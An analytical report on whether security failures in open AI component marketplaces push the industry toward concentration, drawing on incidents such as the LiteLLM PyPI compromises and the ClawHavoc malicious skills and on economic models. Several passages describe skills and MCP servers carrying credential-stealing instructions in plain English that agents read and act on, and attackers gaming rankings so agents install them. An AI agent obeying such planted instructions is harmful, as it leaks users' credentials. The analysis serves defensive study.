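# Do security failures in open AI component marketplaces push the industry toward concentration?

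## The question and what would count as an answer

People who build AI systems seldom write every part themselves. They get many components, parts made by others, from open marketplaces where anyone can publish with little or no prior review, and attackers publish there too. Some observers expect the damage to push the AI industry toward a few large or closed suppliers, as they believe happened with browser extensions, JavaScript packages and mobile apps. This expectation goes back at least to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's 2008 prediction about personal computers.

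In March 2026, for instance, attackers put credential-stealing code into two releases of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. The releases were available for two hours and 32 minutes on PyPI, the registry from which Python tools automatically download packages. They were downloaded more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The code ran on installation and sent keys and files to a remote server. The attackers had reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that the project's build system installed automatically.

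### Who publishes, who checks, who installs

Anyone with an account and two-factor login can publish on PyPI without approval, and the registry gains 700 to 800 new projects a day. Skill marketplaces have required even less. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to learn a task. ClawHub is the official skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, where it can execute commands. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a ClawHub publisher in early 2026 needed only a single file and an account more than a week old, and no skill marketplace tied publications to a verified identity. *ASTELD* (2026) identifies these lax requirements as the root cause of that winter's ClawHavoc campaign, which planted hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub.

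Checking happens mostly after a component goes live, and outsiders do much of it. PyPI received 13 reports about the LiteLLM releases. The first came 79 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took another 72 minutes to quarantine the files. Some marketplaces now check more. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that ClawHub scans its skills for malware and uses a language model to assess each skill's purpose, instructions, install mechanism, credentials and privileges, while its rival SkillsMP publishes no evaluation data. So in practice it can be hard to tell an open marketplace from a vetted store, whose operator reviews components before or after listing and can remove them. A walled garden is easier to recognise. It is a product that accepts components only through its owner's vetted store and does not allow sideloading, which means installing apps from anywhere else.

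Installation is often automated. LiteLLM normally sees 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. The poisoned releases drew about 780 a minute, from which PyPI inferred that 40 to 50% of installs took whatever version was newest. Packages also pull in other packages. Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of them without a version limit that would have kept the bad releases out, according to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). With skills, the agent itself may choose what to install. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw user can type "install skill vetter" and the assistant turns the words into a call to ClawHub; if it is unclear which skill the user means, the assistant searches the marketplace and takes the top result. The ClawHavoc attackers had inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills would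 rank above the real ones.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names close to those of popular ones. The LiteLLM attack instead put malware into a package that people already trusted. Screening newcomers does little to stop an attacker who holds an established publisher's credentials. LiteLLM was attacked this way again in October 2026. According to the company's account (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*), staff had put a master key in a public code repository in May, noticed the mistake and failed to revoke the key. The attacker used it to take the access token of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, then collected two engineers' tokens, pointed the release system at malicious code, triggered a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. After the March attack, LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's scheme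 for replacing long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones, but the October release still came out of the company's own pipeline.

Attackers also cloned existing skills on skills.sh, a skill registry that the cloud company Vercel runs, and added instructions to steal credentials after the harmless copies had gathered installs, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that the security firm Zenity Labs had identified, but installed copies remained until users deleted them.

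### What an AI system takes from others

Packages such as LiteLLM supply ordinary code. Model hubs such as Hugging Face host open-weight models, which are trained models whose parameters anyone can download and run. Running one requires other software, such as the model servers Ollama and vLLM. Yang, Zheng and colleagues observe in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that the people who deploy this software are often individuals or small teams with limited security expertise. Browser extensions, small programs that add functions to a web browser, put AI assistants inside the pages a user reads.

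MCP servers are programs that give AI agents tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from late 2024. Without a standard, connecting M models to N data sources takes up to M × N separate connectors. With one, each model and each source needs a single adapter, for a total of M + N. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate stage before MCP, in which plugins such as OpenAI's worked only with one vendor's models. For tools, then, the industry moved from a closed arrangement to an open one, which is a counterexample to the claim that it naturally moves toward closure. However, the host application, the program the user runs, still passes on every tool request and can require approval first. Its owner could use that position to control which servers users may connect.

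Unlike a package, an MCP server or skill can carry an attack written in plain English, because an agent reads a tool's description or a skill's instructions as part of its working context. Scanners that look for malicious code therefore have less to find, as *ASTELD* notes about ClawHavoc. For the same reason, *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) treats ClawHub as part of OpenClaw's trust boundary, the set of things whose failure compromises the agent. If shared scanning works less well on these components than on packages, the pull toward closed suppliers could be stronger in AI than it was for npm, JavaScript's counterpart to PyPI, but this is a conjecture that needs its own evidence.

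### Four outcomes under one name

"Concentration" in this debate covers four different outcomes, and people often offer evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

Market concentration is a rise in the share of use or revenue that the few largest suppliers hold. For example, the ten biggest publishers on a skill marketplace might go from a third of installs to two thirds. Vertical integration means that a platform owner makes or buys components that others used to supply, as Apple did in 2013 when it built a flashlight into the iPhone's software and left the makers of flashlight apps with little to offer. Gatekeeping means that one body controls which components a marketplace may list or a user may install, without owning them. Vercel acted as a gatekeeper when it removed the cloned skills from skills.sh. Shared safeguards are security work that several parties pay for or govern jointly,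 without changing who owns the components. For example, Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supports the jobs of two people who handle security for PyPI and the Python Software Foundation.

Concentration does not depend only on how many publishers a marketplace excludes. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose a marketplace has 100 publishers with 1% of installs each, for an index of 100, and a new identity check drives half of them away. If the remaining 50 split the installs evenly, the index rises to 200, which is still far from concentrated. Now suppose the check drives nobody away, but users begin to favour publishers with a "verified" badge until four of them have 20% each and the other 96 share the rest. The index is then about 1,600.

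The answer also depends on which market one measures. JavaScript developers overwhelmingly use a single registry, npm, and anyone may publish on it, so the market for registries is highly concentrated while the supply of packages is open.

The usual historical claim seems narrower than a claim about concentration. Gaire and colleagues write that supply-chain abuse "eventually forced providers to adopt stronger signing, publisher verification, and reputation mechanisms" for browser extensions, npm and PyPI. These are all forms of gatekeeping or shared safeguards, and their adoption doesn't show whether use became concentrated among fewer publishers. The passage is also background in a survey of MCP's risks and doesn't test the historical claim.

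### The claim as a chain

The claim has four parts: failures occur in open marketplaces, users or owners react, use moves to fewer or closed suppliers, and the shift lasts. All four must hold, so someone who gave each part a probability of 0.7, given that the earlier ones are true, should give the whole claim only 0.24.

The easiest link to show is that failures occur, but even here the numbers are uncertain. PyPI counted 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, while Hnyk counted 46,996 in 46 minutes from a public dataset. PyPI's figure is better because the registry controlled the quarantine and knows when it took effect, but a download doesn't necessarily mean that someone was harmed. The security firm CloudSEK put the number of affected organisations at about 2,500. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) relays the firm's warning that this figure is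 reconstructed exposure and needs independent checking. The claim needs a rate, such as malicious components per thousand installs, and the same rate for vetted stores. If the two rates were similar, openness would not explain the failures.

Evidence of a reaction has to tie a decision to an incident, for example through a rule change whose announcement names the attack or a dated purchasing policy. A firm can also react without leaving the open marketplace. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that on 11 May 2026 TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, released 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and stole credentials from some of the company's code repositories. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026),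 OpenAI describes replacing its signing certificates and continuing to roll out controls it had begun to deploy after an earlier incident, including a setting that refuses very new package versions and software that checks where a package came from. The two devices had not yet received those controls. None of these measures moves OpenAI off npm. This is one firm's public account, but it describes a serious failure and a substantial reaction without the retreat from open marketplaces that the claim depends on.

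To test whether use moved, an analyst needs market shares from before and after the security failure, with the market's boundaries fixed in advance. Growth in a marketplace's catalogue is not enough. ClawHub held 2,857 skills when the firm Koi Security audited it in early 2026 and more than 56,000 by the time of *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, so the ClawHavoc scandal did not stop people from publishing there. But these figures count listings, not installs, and ClawHub's share of all skill installs could have fallen over the same period.

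It takes years to tell whether a shift lasts, because alarm fades and precautions slow people down. In the week of the October attack, seven months after the first, LiteLLM had relaxed a rule requiring releases to be approved by an account locked to a physical device in its office, because it wanted to ship faster. (Wang adds that the stolen owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.) Users who move to a closed supplier after an attack may also drift back.

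### Rival explanations

Closed suppliers can gain for reasons that have little to do with malware. Through network effects, users go where the components are and publishers go where the users are, so an early lead reinforces itself. Convenience favours whatever store comes with the product, and it includes reliability. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Wang et al., 2026) points out that a half-broken skill can return incomplete results without reporting an error. A buyer who has had this happen may prefer a big supplier even though no attacker was involved. A platform owner can also price its own components below what independents can afford, or bundle them for free. An owner that takes a commission on every sale profits from closing other sales routes, whatever the state of security. Regulation can work in either direction, by loading small publishers with compliance costs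 or by forcing a platform to admit rival stores.

Growth in closed stores after malware appears is weak evidence that malware caused the growth. Popularity draws both customers and attackers, so malware and store revenue will tend to rise together on any successful platform even if neither affects the other. Some stores were also never open. Apple reviewed iPhone apps from the day its App Store opened in 2008, so the store's later growth cannot be a retreat from an open predecessor of its own. Owners' stated reasons do not settle the matter either, because a ban on outside installs may protect both users and the owner's commission, and the owner will cite user protection.

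Comparing a market that suffered a large attack with a similar one that did not is more useful than looking at the order of events in one market. Suppose a closed store's share rises from 40% to 55% in the attacked market and from 42% to 54% in the other. The estimated effect of the attack is 3 points, because 12 points of the 15-point rise also occurred without an attack. This estimate assumes that the share would otherwise have risen equally in both markets. It also assumes that news of the attack did not frighten buyers in the second market, and if it did, 3 points is too low.

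Few sources offer such a clean comparison, so the answer has to draw on several kinds of evidence, each with different gaps. Economic models show when buyers would leave an open marketplace and when an owner would gain by closing one, but not whether those conditions hold in any real market. Scans measure how much malware a marketplace carries, but not how anyone responds to it. A rule change with a known date comes closest to an experiment because researchers can count publishers and installs before and after it, though owners often change several rules at once. Market-share studies show where usage moved but seldom explain why it moved.

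Case histories can rule out a security failure as the cause of a store's closure, for example when the store closed before the malware appeared, but people remember the dramatic cases and forget the marketplaces that stayed open and did fine. Court records are the best source on motive because they contain internal documents and sworn testimony, although each side's lawyers choose what to put forward. Surveys collect the reasons buyers give, but a company may say it distrusts open models and keep downloading them, so download data are better evidence of whether use has shifted.

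## What economic theory predicts

In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), Zittrain calls a system "generative" when it accepts contributions from anyone who follows a few basic rules. He argues that such systems bring in viruses, spam and identity theft along with useful programs. If security problems get worse and fear spreads, he expects ordinary users to start preferring some form of lockdown, which would shift the market toward devices whose makers control what runs on them. He illustrates the difference with two machines that Steve Jobs introduced thirty years apart. The Apple II ran any program that anyone wrote for it, while the first iPhone ran only what Apple had put there. Apple was then preparing its App Store, which Zittrain saw as part of the same shift because outsiders could write programs but Apple would choose which ones people could install.

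The argument depends on why users choose the closed device. At the iPhone's launch, Jobs said "You don't want your phone to be like a PC" and explained that a few bad apps might stop the phone from making calls. He was worried about reliability rather than attacks.

### Would users really leave?

In *The Problem Is Software Controlled By Its Developer*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, agreed with Zittrain that people should keep general-purpose computers but rejected his forecast that security problems would drive users in large numbers to restricted devices. Most users ignored security problems, he wrote, and a device that can only browse the web does nothing against phishing, the threat that did worry people. In his account, they bought restricted devices because the devices were small, or because the makers sold them below cost and recovered the money later through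 charges on games or phone service. He also noted Apple's report that owners had unlocked 25% of iPhones.

The unlocking figure shows that many buyers of a closed device did not value the restrictions. It is weak evidence of what the other 75% wanted, since some may have welcomed the restrictions and others may have been afraid to break them, as Stallman suspected. Stallman's point about price is a stronger objection to the forecast, because price would lead to the same growth in closed devices without malware. The technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer argued instead that open and closed systems could continue to coexist, each serving the people who wanted it.

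By 2015 the iPhone had become more open than at its launch, because the App Store allowed tens of thousands of outside programs. Zittrain (2015), in *The Future of the Internet*, called the store a hybrid of the open PC and the sealed appliance. He still thought security concerns had largely prompted the change, and he named "industry concentration in operating systems" as a result. This claim goes further than the 2008 essay, which was mainly about who controls what runs on a device, and he gave no market shares to support it.

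Operating systems were concentrated before app stores existed. Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, puts Windows at about 91% of the PC market and Apple's system at 7.5%. Windows reached that position while accepting programs from anyone, so an operating system can become dominant without a vetted store and without users switching to it to avoid malware. Industry structure may explain more of the concentration than security does, because an operating system is expensive to develop but almost free to copy, and users want the system that other users have.

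### How attackers and users divide a market

In Zittrain's account, users respond to attackers, but attackers also respond to users, because a popular system offers more victims. Arce models both responses with two competing platforms. Each user and each attacker picks one platform. Platform 1 has a share s of the users and repels an attack with probability p, while platform 2 has a share 1 − s and repels an attack with probability q.

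The payoff from breaking into a platform grows with its share of users, so a successful attack on platform 1 is worth s. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − p, and it earns something only if it meets people who use platform 1, who are also a fraction s of all users. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − p)s². The same reasoning gives (1 − q)(1 − s)² for an attack on platform 2. If one of these were larger, every attacker would move there. A stable split requires them to be equal:

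(1 − p)s² = (1 − q)(1 − s)²

Rearranging and taking square roots gives the ratio of the two shares:

s/(1 − s) = √((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose p = 0.6 and q = 0.4. Platform 2 lets through 60% of attacks and platform 1 lets through 40%, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio of platform 1's users to platform 2's is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22. Platform 1 therefore has only about 55% of the users, even though it lets through a third fewer attacks than platform 2.

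Attackers also have to split between the platforms so that users have no reason to switch. For the same numbers, about 92% of malware in the model goes to platform 1, the safer one, because its security attracts more users and that makes it a better target. Of every 100 attacks, about 37 succeed on platform 1 and 5 on platform 2. A raw count of incidents could therefore make the safer marketplace look seven times worse.

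The market stays divided only if users prefer whichever platform attackers are not targeting. In Arce's model, this requires p(1 − q) < 1 − p and q(1 − p) < 1 − q. The example meets both conditions, since 0.36 is less than 0.4 and 0.16 is less than 0.6, but it meets the first only narrowly. The conditions also limit the safer platform's lead. The first condition means that (1 − q)/(1 − p) must be below 1/p. Because q cannot be negative, the same ratio also cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). As p rises, 1/p falls and 1/(1 − p) grows, and they meet at p = 0.5, where both equal 2, so the ratio cannot exceed 2. The ratio of shares is the square root of this ratio, so it cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41, and the safer platform's share stays below 59%.

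Past that point, users prefer the safer platform even if every attacker targets it, and the model has no equilibrium with a divided market. Two fairly secure platforms can easily cross this limit. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, p(1 − q) is 0.18 and 1 − p is only 0.1. The model can therefore describe a modest lead or the end of a divided market, but not a closed store that gradually takes 80% of users while an open one keeps the rest. It also fits AI components only loosely, because a developer can install packages from several places at once and a poisoned package harms only the people who install it, whereas Arce considers a flaw that every user of a platform shares.

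Arce (2019), in *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition*, models platforms that choose how much security to provide in a market that would normally tip to a single winner, because users benefit from each other's presence, fixed costs are high and switching is expensive. One platform takes the whole market if neither offers any security, but with security both can survive. A flaw in the bigger platform exposes all of its users at once, which gives the smaller one a chance to compete by being safer.

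Two platforms can coexist only if no user gains by switching and neither platform gains by changing its security to win one more user. Both must also at least break even, and a small platform is most likely to fail this condition because it can spend on security only what its users bring in. If competing on security costs more than that, the larger platform becomes a monopoly. Arce adds that Linux, as a non-profit, has more freedom to compete on security than Apple does. The analysis does not estimate how often real markets meet these conditions, so the outcome depends heavily on what security costs a small supplier.

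### What vetting costs at different sizes

In the 2019 model, protecting one more user costs almost nothing, while improving protection for everyone costs money. Suppose a marketplace spends $5 million a year on scanners, reviewers and staff who respond to reports at night. That is 10 cents per user for a marketplace with 50 million users and $10 per user for one with 500,000. If a safer marketplace is worth $2 a year to the average user, the large marketplace can cover the expense many times over, but the small one cannot cover it.

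Part of the cost of vetting, however, grows with the number of components. PyPI gains about 274,000 new projects a year. Human review at $50 per project would cost about $13.7 million a year, not counting updates to existing projects, while an automatic scan at ten cents each would cost about $27,000. A marketplace with a few hundred components could afford to review every one by hand, but a large open registry could not. Size helps most when vetting consists of an expensive system that someone builds once and runs for everybody.

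Marketplaces can also buy such a system together. If ten marketplaces with 500,000 users each shared the $5 million, they would pay $1 a user, and no user would have to switch marketplaces. Scale economies in vetting should therefore concentrate the vetting work, but they should concentrate the supply of components, or the marketplaces themselves, only if vetting is hard to share. A platform owner may have reasons to make sharing hard, for example by refusing to publish its scan results, but then the owner's conduct causes the concentration as much as the cost of security does.

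### One supplier or several

Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020), in *Efficient Cyber Risk*, ask whether customers are better off with a single provider. In their model, which is set in finance, a client entrusts assets to a provider and offers a fee, the provider decides how much to spend on security, and a thief then decides how hard to attack. If the theft succeeds, the client loses the assets but the provider loses only its fee, so the client has to offer a fee high enough to give the provider a reason to spend on security.

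Suppose a thief can steal half of the assets, two available providers start out equally secure, and the assets are worth 20 on a scale where each provider's starting security is 1. The formulas give a 35% chance of a successful attack with one provider and a 43% chance at each provider with two. But the lone provider charges twice the fee, and a breach at one of two providers reaches only half of the assets. Clients in the model also dislike one large loss more than two losses half the size. They do at least as well with two providers as with one at every market size where there is something to protect. The providers, however, earn at least as much by merging.

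In smaller markets, two similar providers are at least as safe as one, so the trade-off arises only in large markets. Brolley and colleagues show that even in large markets, a minimum security requirement can make two providers as safe as one while leaving clients better off. They say governments should be wary of mergers that firms justify on security grounds.

In the model, a single provider is safer than two equally good providers only at sizes where its fee exceeds 100% of the assets it protects. The fee can be this high because the model requires the client to complete the transaction at any price. A real client would refuse, so the model cannot be used to determine at what size a single provider would become the safer choice in an actual market.

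Brolley and colleagues also treat a common security system as if it were a merged provider, because one successful attack exposes everything the system protects. This complicates the case for shared safeguards, since ten marketplaces that use the same scanner also share its blind spots. Brolley and colleagues would still let competitors exchange information about attacks, which spreads knowledge without making everyone depend on the same defence.

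### How the supplier earns its money

In *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, de Cornière and Taylor (2021) find that the effect of competition on security depends on the business model. In their model, hackers prefer larger firms, and a firm's breaches are proportional to its number of customers and to the square of the share of vulnerabilities it leaves unfixed. The share is squared because good protection discourages some attacks and stops more of those that still occur, so a firm that halves its unfixed vulnerabilities has a quarter as many breaches.

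Two competing firms that charge for their products will both spend too little on security. A firm becomes a bigger target as it grows, so customers who understand this hesitate to join the larger firm. Each firm therefore gains less from cutting its price, and prices stay higher. Better security removes the hesitation and leads to fiercer price competition, which neither firm wants.

Better-informed customers make the problem worse. Suppose a breach costs the firm 1 and each customer 2, hackers gain 1 per customer, and the cost of fixing vulnerabilities is set at 1. In equilibrium, each firm fixes 40% of its vulnerabilities if no customer pays attention to security, but only 25% if all of them do. The best level for society would be 67%. A certification scheme that helped customers compare suppliers could therefore reduce security in this kind of market.

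A firm that earns its money from advertising, or otherwise without charging users, does not compete on price. It attracts users by being safer, so competition raises its security spending, sometimes beyond the efficient level. An ad-funded monopolist, by contrast, spends too little because it cannot charge for safety. A monopolist that sets a price spends the efficient amount, provided enough of its customers care about security, because it can charge them for what they value. A move toward a single supplier could therefore improve security in a market with prices and reduce it in a market without them.

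Most AI component marketplaces charge users nothing, so they are closer to the advertising case. If that case applies, competition between marketplaces should increase vetting as long as some users compare them on safety. But PyPI belongs to a non-profit foundation and does not maximise profit, and a company that runs a skill marketplace to sell access to its models may care less about each extra visitor than an advertiser-funded site does.

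Firms may also neglect security while competing for dominance. Arce draws on a 2001 argument by the security engineer Ross Anderson that firms racing to win a market have little reason to impose strict security standards on the outside developers they need, especially since the harm falls mainly on users. ClawHub's lax early entry rules fit this pattern. If a platform relaxed its rules to grow and tightened them once it had won, it would look to outsiders as if attacks had forced it to close. Its share would be high when it tightened the rules, but the security failures would be a result of the race, not the cause of its dominance.

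### When platforms connect to each other

Standards such as the Model Context Protocol let a component work with many products, and attackers can use the same connections. Comino, Fedele and Manenti (2025), in *Cyber(in)security and Interoperability in Digital Services*, model this with two platforms and a number g between 0 and 1 that measures how interoperable they are. A hacker who breaks into one platform reaches all of its users and a fraction g of the other's. If platform 1 has a share m₁ of users and security a₁, and platform 2 has m₂ and a₂, the chance that platform 1 suffers a breach is:

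(1 − a₁)(m₁ + g·m₂) + g(1 − a₂)(m₂ + g·m₁)

The first term covers direct attacks, and the second covers attacks that arrive through the other platform. Suppose both platforms have security of 0.8 and half of the users. With no interoperability, the breach probability is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. At g = 0.5, direct attacks contribute 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%, because each break-in now reaches more people and hackers try harder. Indirect attacks add 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75, or 7.5%, for a total of 22.5%. To return to 10%, both platforms would have to raise security from 0.8 to about 0.91.

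Whether they do so depends on who bears the loss from a breach. Connection gives a platform more to lose, which encourages spending on security, but it also lets each platform rely on the other's spending. With one of the paper's sets of values, in which a platform loses slightly more from a breach than a user does, equilibrium security rises enough to hold the breach probability at about 40% as g goes from 0 to 0.5. With the other set, in which the platform loses less than the user, the probability rises from about 44% to 64%. Openness is therefore much more dangerous when suppliers can pass the damage on to their users.

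The two platforms' incentives to interoperate also differ if one is larger. In simulations where one platform starts with four times as many users as its rival, the larger platform invests more in security, gains less from interoperability and is more likely to refuse it. The smaller platform benefits more from interoperability and can rely on the larger one's security spending. Comino and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires some large messaging services to work with rivals, lets the large service restrict a rival that does not match its level of security. A large platform that cuts off smaller ones may therefore have a real security reason, though the refusal also protects its market position.

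### What liability does to small marketplaces

Lawmakers could make a marketplace pay for the harm that its components cause. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that hosts safe and harmful publishers, charges them for access to users, and can pay to detect and block the harmful ones. If harmful publishers can pay for the damage they do, making them liable is enough. But malware authors are usually anonymous or out of reach. When publishers can't be made to pay, holding the platform liable for at least some of the harm they leave uncompensated gives it a reason to raise its charges or audit publishers more carefully.

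Higher charges work only if harmful publishers are the first to leave. A thief who expects to sell stolen credentials would probably pay a listing fee that a hobbyist would not, so the fee would mostly drive hobbyists off a component marketplace. In that case, auditing is the useful response. Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability is often below the full remaining harm, because a platform that ignores publishers' gains can audit too much. The best level is lower still where users choose each transaction, because worried users buy less, which hurts the platform. It can also be lower when platforms compete. If users can see how carefully a platform audits and take all the harm into account, platform liability is unnecessary and may reduce welfare.

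The law can also affect market structure, whether or not it improves vetting. If a rule in effect requires the $5 million system described above, a marketplace with 500,000 users pays $10 a user while its larger rival pays 10 cents. Small marketplaces may close, and large ones may raise the fees they charge publishers, which reduces the number of publishers. Liability may also lead a platform to integrate vertically and sell its own components, because it can inspect those more easily than other people's. Exemptions for small marketplaces reduce the pressure toward concentration, but they leave the least-checked components on the marketplaces with the fewest resources.

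*Safety versus performance* (2025) models competition between AI companies and concludes that safety pressure can lower barriers to entry, which would work against concentration. A well-known company has more to lose from a safety scandal than a newcomer, so it has to give up more performance to avoid one. Some laws add to the difference, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which places heavier duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. The paper covers companies' own language models and extends to social media, but it does not cover malicious components. The same reasoning applies to them if large marketplaces face most of the scrutiny after an attack. It would not hold if customers responded by demanding proof of security from everyone, because newcomers would have the most trouble supplying it.

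### Predictions that data could test

The models make conflicting predictions, and measurements could show which are right. The table lists what each model predicts and what evidence would count against it.

| Theory | Expected result | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zittrain: users flee to lockdown | After a serious attack, existing users move from the open marketplace to a closed one, faster than users of a similar marketplace that escaped attack | Users stay, or leave both marketplaces at the same rate |
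| Stallman: users ignore the problem | Closed products gain where they are cheaper or handier, whatever the malware record | Closed products gain after attacks with no change in price or convenience |
| Arce, 2016: attackers follow users | The safer marketplace leads modestly and draws more attacks | Attacks do not rise as a marketplace gains share |
| Arce, 2019: small rivals must afford security | When vetting gets dearer, small marketplaces close unless they can share the cost | Small marketplaces survive with vetting of their own |
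| Brolley and colleagues: one provider is safer but dearer | In large markets, a dominant provider has fewer incidents and higher fees | Incidents are as common, or fees as low, as under competition |
| de Cornière and Taylor: income source decides | Competition raises security where users pay nothing | Free marketplaces with rivals vet no better than free ones without |
| Comino and colleagues: size shapes openness | Larger platforms spend more on security and resist connecting to small ones | Larger platforms connect as readily as smaller ones |
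| Hua and Spier: liability improves vetting | Marketplaces raise publisher charges or block more publishers after liability begins | Neither charges nor blocking change |

Some of these tests need better data than marketplaces usually publish. Arce expects more attacks on the larger platform, while Brolley and colleagues expect fewer successful ones at a dominant provider. Both could be true, so researchers have to separate attempted attacks from successful ones. To estimate Arce's p and q directly, a researcher could, for example, submit harmless test components that imitate malware to several marketplaces and record what share gets through.

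Existing studies conflict on whether software makers release security patches faster when they face more competition. De Cornière and Taylor cite a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues that found they do, and a 2019 study by Jo that found the opposite. Both concern how quickly firms repair their own products, so neither measures how users respond when someone else's component turns out to be malicious.

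## How much malware open and vetted marketplaces carry

The claim that attacks drive people from open marketplaces to closed suppliers assumes that closed suppliers carry less malware, or at least that buyers have grounds to think so. The best test is Android, where phone owners can install apps from Google's vetted store, rival stores or files they find themselves, and one research team has measured all these routes on the same phones. The evidence on browser extensions and agent skills is less complete. In every case, the malware rate depends on how the researchers defined "malicious" and what total they divided by.

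### Listings, installs and victims

The March attack on LiteLLM looks small when measured by malicious projects and large when measured by downloads. A scan of PyPI during the attack would have found one malicious project among hundreds of thousands, but the compromised releases were downloaded about 119,000 times. The number of victims is harder to determine because one company's build system can download the same package many times in an hour.

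The rate of malware per install matters to someone about to install a component, because it is the chance that the install goes wrong. The rate per listing matters more to a marketplace operator deciding how many reviewers to hire. Buyers' reactions probably depend on the number of victims, because a malicious skill that nobody installed gives buyers no reason to leave. Most published figures are rates per listing, because anyone can copy a public catalogue and scan it. An attacker can inflate such a rate by uploading a thousand copies of an unpopular component.

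### Android phones

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias et al., 2020) used logs from a large security vendor's Android product. The logs covered 12 million devices from June to September 2019 and recorded which program had installed each app. The researchers could confidently identify that program for 24% of the 1.7 billion installs, and they found similar results when they analyzed all the installs.

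The researchers looked up 4.6 million of the 34.6 million app files on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, and called a file unwanted if at least four engines flagged it. About 60% of the unwanted files were adware and similar nuisances, and 40% were malware. They treated every file they had not looked up as clean, so their rates are probably too low.

| Route to the phone | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Flagged share of files | Risk per install (Google Play = 1) |
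|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Alternative markets | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Restored backups | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Package installers, mostly manual installs | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | about 20 |
| Software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | about 20 |

Google Play delivered most of the unwanted apps because it delivered most apps overall. Its rate of unwanted apps per file was the lowest of any large distribution route. The rate for alternative markets was about five times as high, at 3.2%. Apps that came directly through a web browser had a rate of 3.8% but made up under 0.1% of installs.

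The file rates cannot be multiplied by the install shares, because the 0.6% and 3.2% count each file once, however many phones installed it, while the 87.2% and 67.5% count installs. Multiplying them would suggest that alternative markets delivered about 35% as many unwanted installs as Play, when the real figure was about 15%. The last column of the table uses only install shares. Alternative markets' share of unwanted installs was 1.8 times their share of all installs, while Play's was 0.77 times. An install from an alternative market was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Play, which is about half the ratio that the file rates suggest.

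Manual installs are the nearest thing on Android to having no marketplace, and they were roughly 20 times as risky as installs from Play. Kotzias and colleagues point out that some of these users may have wanted the flagged app. Apps that came on the phone were about as risky as manual installs, even though phone makers and carriers choose them and users often cannot remove them. This is harder to fit into a contrast between open and closed. The researchers think these companies were probably installing apps for advertising money. Close control therefore went with low risk at Google but high risk at some of the firms that sold the phones.

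Rates also varied widely among alternative markets. Antivirus engines flagged 0.7% of the files from Amazon's store, 0.9% from the phone maker Vivo's and 1.2% from Samsung's, all close to Google's 0.6%. They flagged 10.5% from the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% from Huawei's. Kotzias and colleagues credit Google's vetting for its low rate, which is plausible, but the stores also served different countries and carried different apps. One of the most commonly flagged families was a tool that hides an app's code, and legitimate developers use such tools too. If these tools were more common in some countries, the rates there would overstate the amount of malware. Still, the low rates at Amazon, Vivo and Samsung suggest that an alternative store need not be dangerous.

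Despite vetting, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app over the four months, and 11.2% encountered malware. Requiring 14 engines to agree lowers the first figure to 10%, and requiring only two raises it to 24%. An earlier study found that 15% of the Windows machines in a large company had at least one antivirus detection over four months in 2014, and Kotzias and colleagues conclude that Android did not seem any safer. The comparison is loose because it sets consumer phones beside office computers five years apart. The most widespread malware in the logs, a family called Necro, appeared on 680,000 devices. A supply-chain attack had put it inside popular apps on Google Play, a vetted store. One was the document scanner CamScanner, whose developers blamed another company's advertising library.

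*ModZoo* (Saavedra, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) avoids one weakness of the first study, differences in the mix of apps, by comparing versions of the same app. It collected 146,000 apps in late 2022 from 13 markets that specialise in modified apps, such as games with unlimited coins or music players with the paid features unlocked, and matched 93% of them to Google Play apps. VirusTotal flagged nearly 9% of the modified apps as malicious, about ten times the rate for the Play versions. However, these markets exist to distribute altered and pirated software, so they represent the worst of the open marketplaces. Their users also come to avoid paying, and malware does not remove that reason, which fits Stallman's view that price matters more to users than security.

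### Browser extensions

Chrome has largely limited its users to Google's own store since 2014, so the extension studies mostly measure how much gets through vetting. Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015) report in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* that the screening system they helped run at Google caught 96.5% of malicious extensions. Over three years Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all extensions submitted, and removed half within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped early detection, and these reached more than 50 million users.

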